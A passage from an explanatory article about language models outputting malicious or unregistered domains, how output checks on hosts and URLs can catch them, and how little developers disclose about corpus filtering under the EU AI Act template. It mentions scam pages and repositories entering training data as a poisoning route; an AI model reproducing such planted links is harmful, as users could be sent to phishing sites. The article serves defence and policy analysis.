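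Unlike corpus filtering, an output check can use current lists of malicious sites, and it catches listed addresses whether the model memorised them, guessed them or found them through search. It has to check hosts as well as complete URLs, because code often stores the first part of an address in one place and adds the rest later.

A check on the domains in a model's answers should also flag unregistered ones. Unit 42 found about 250,000 of these in its two models' answers, and anyone could buy one. In the postal-service case, a lookup on the day of the answer would have found no malicious site, but code saved that day would have contacted the phishing domain three weeks later. A coding tool could repeat the check whenever someone runs or updates the program.

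### What developers disclose

Few commercial developers publish enough for outsiders to judge their filtering. Chen and colleagues looked for basic facts about the eleven models they tested, and they list the training corpus of nine as unspecified. For the other two they give only a token count, and one of those counts is an unofficial estimate.

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The summary must name the main public datasets. For pages that the developer crawled itself, it must also give the crawler's name, the collection period and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer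 domains.

If a domain is listed, an outsider knows that the developer collected pages from it, but not which pages or how many remained after filtering. GitHub would probably be listed for many models, but the listing would not show whether the solanaapis repositories were included. A scam site with a few dozen pages could easily fall outside the top 10 per cent. Developers who rely on Common Crawl can name it as a public dataset, which gives outsiders even less information about individual sites.

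Developers filling in the template also describe how they avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law, for example with blocklists, keywords or classifiers. The description can be general and omit trade secrets, so "We filter URLs with a blocklist" could refer to a current phishing feed or an old list of pornography sites. The template doesn't require error rates or test results.

Anyone can check an open dataset such as FineWeb by looking up its domains and searching its text. With a closed model, an outsider can test only the answers, which are hard to interpret. A high rate of malicious links may come from guessing, and a low rate may come from refusals or output checks, as it partly did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even if the corpus is still full of scam pages. To judge the filtering, an outsider would need to ask the developer for the names and dates of the lists, the number of pages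 removed in each category, and the share of test pages that got through.
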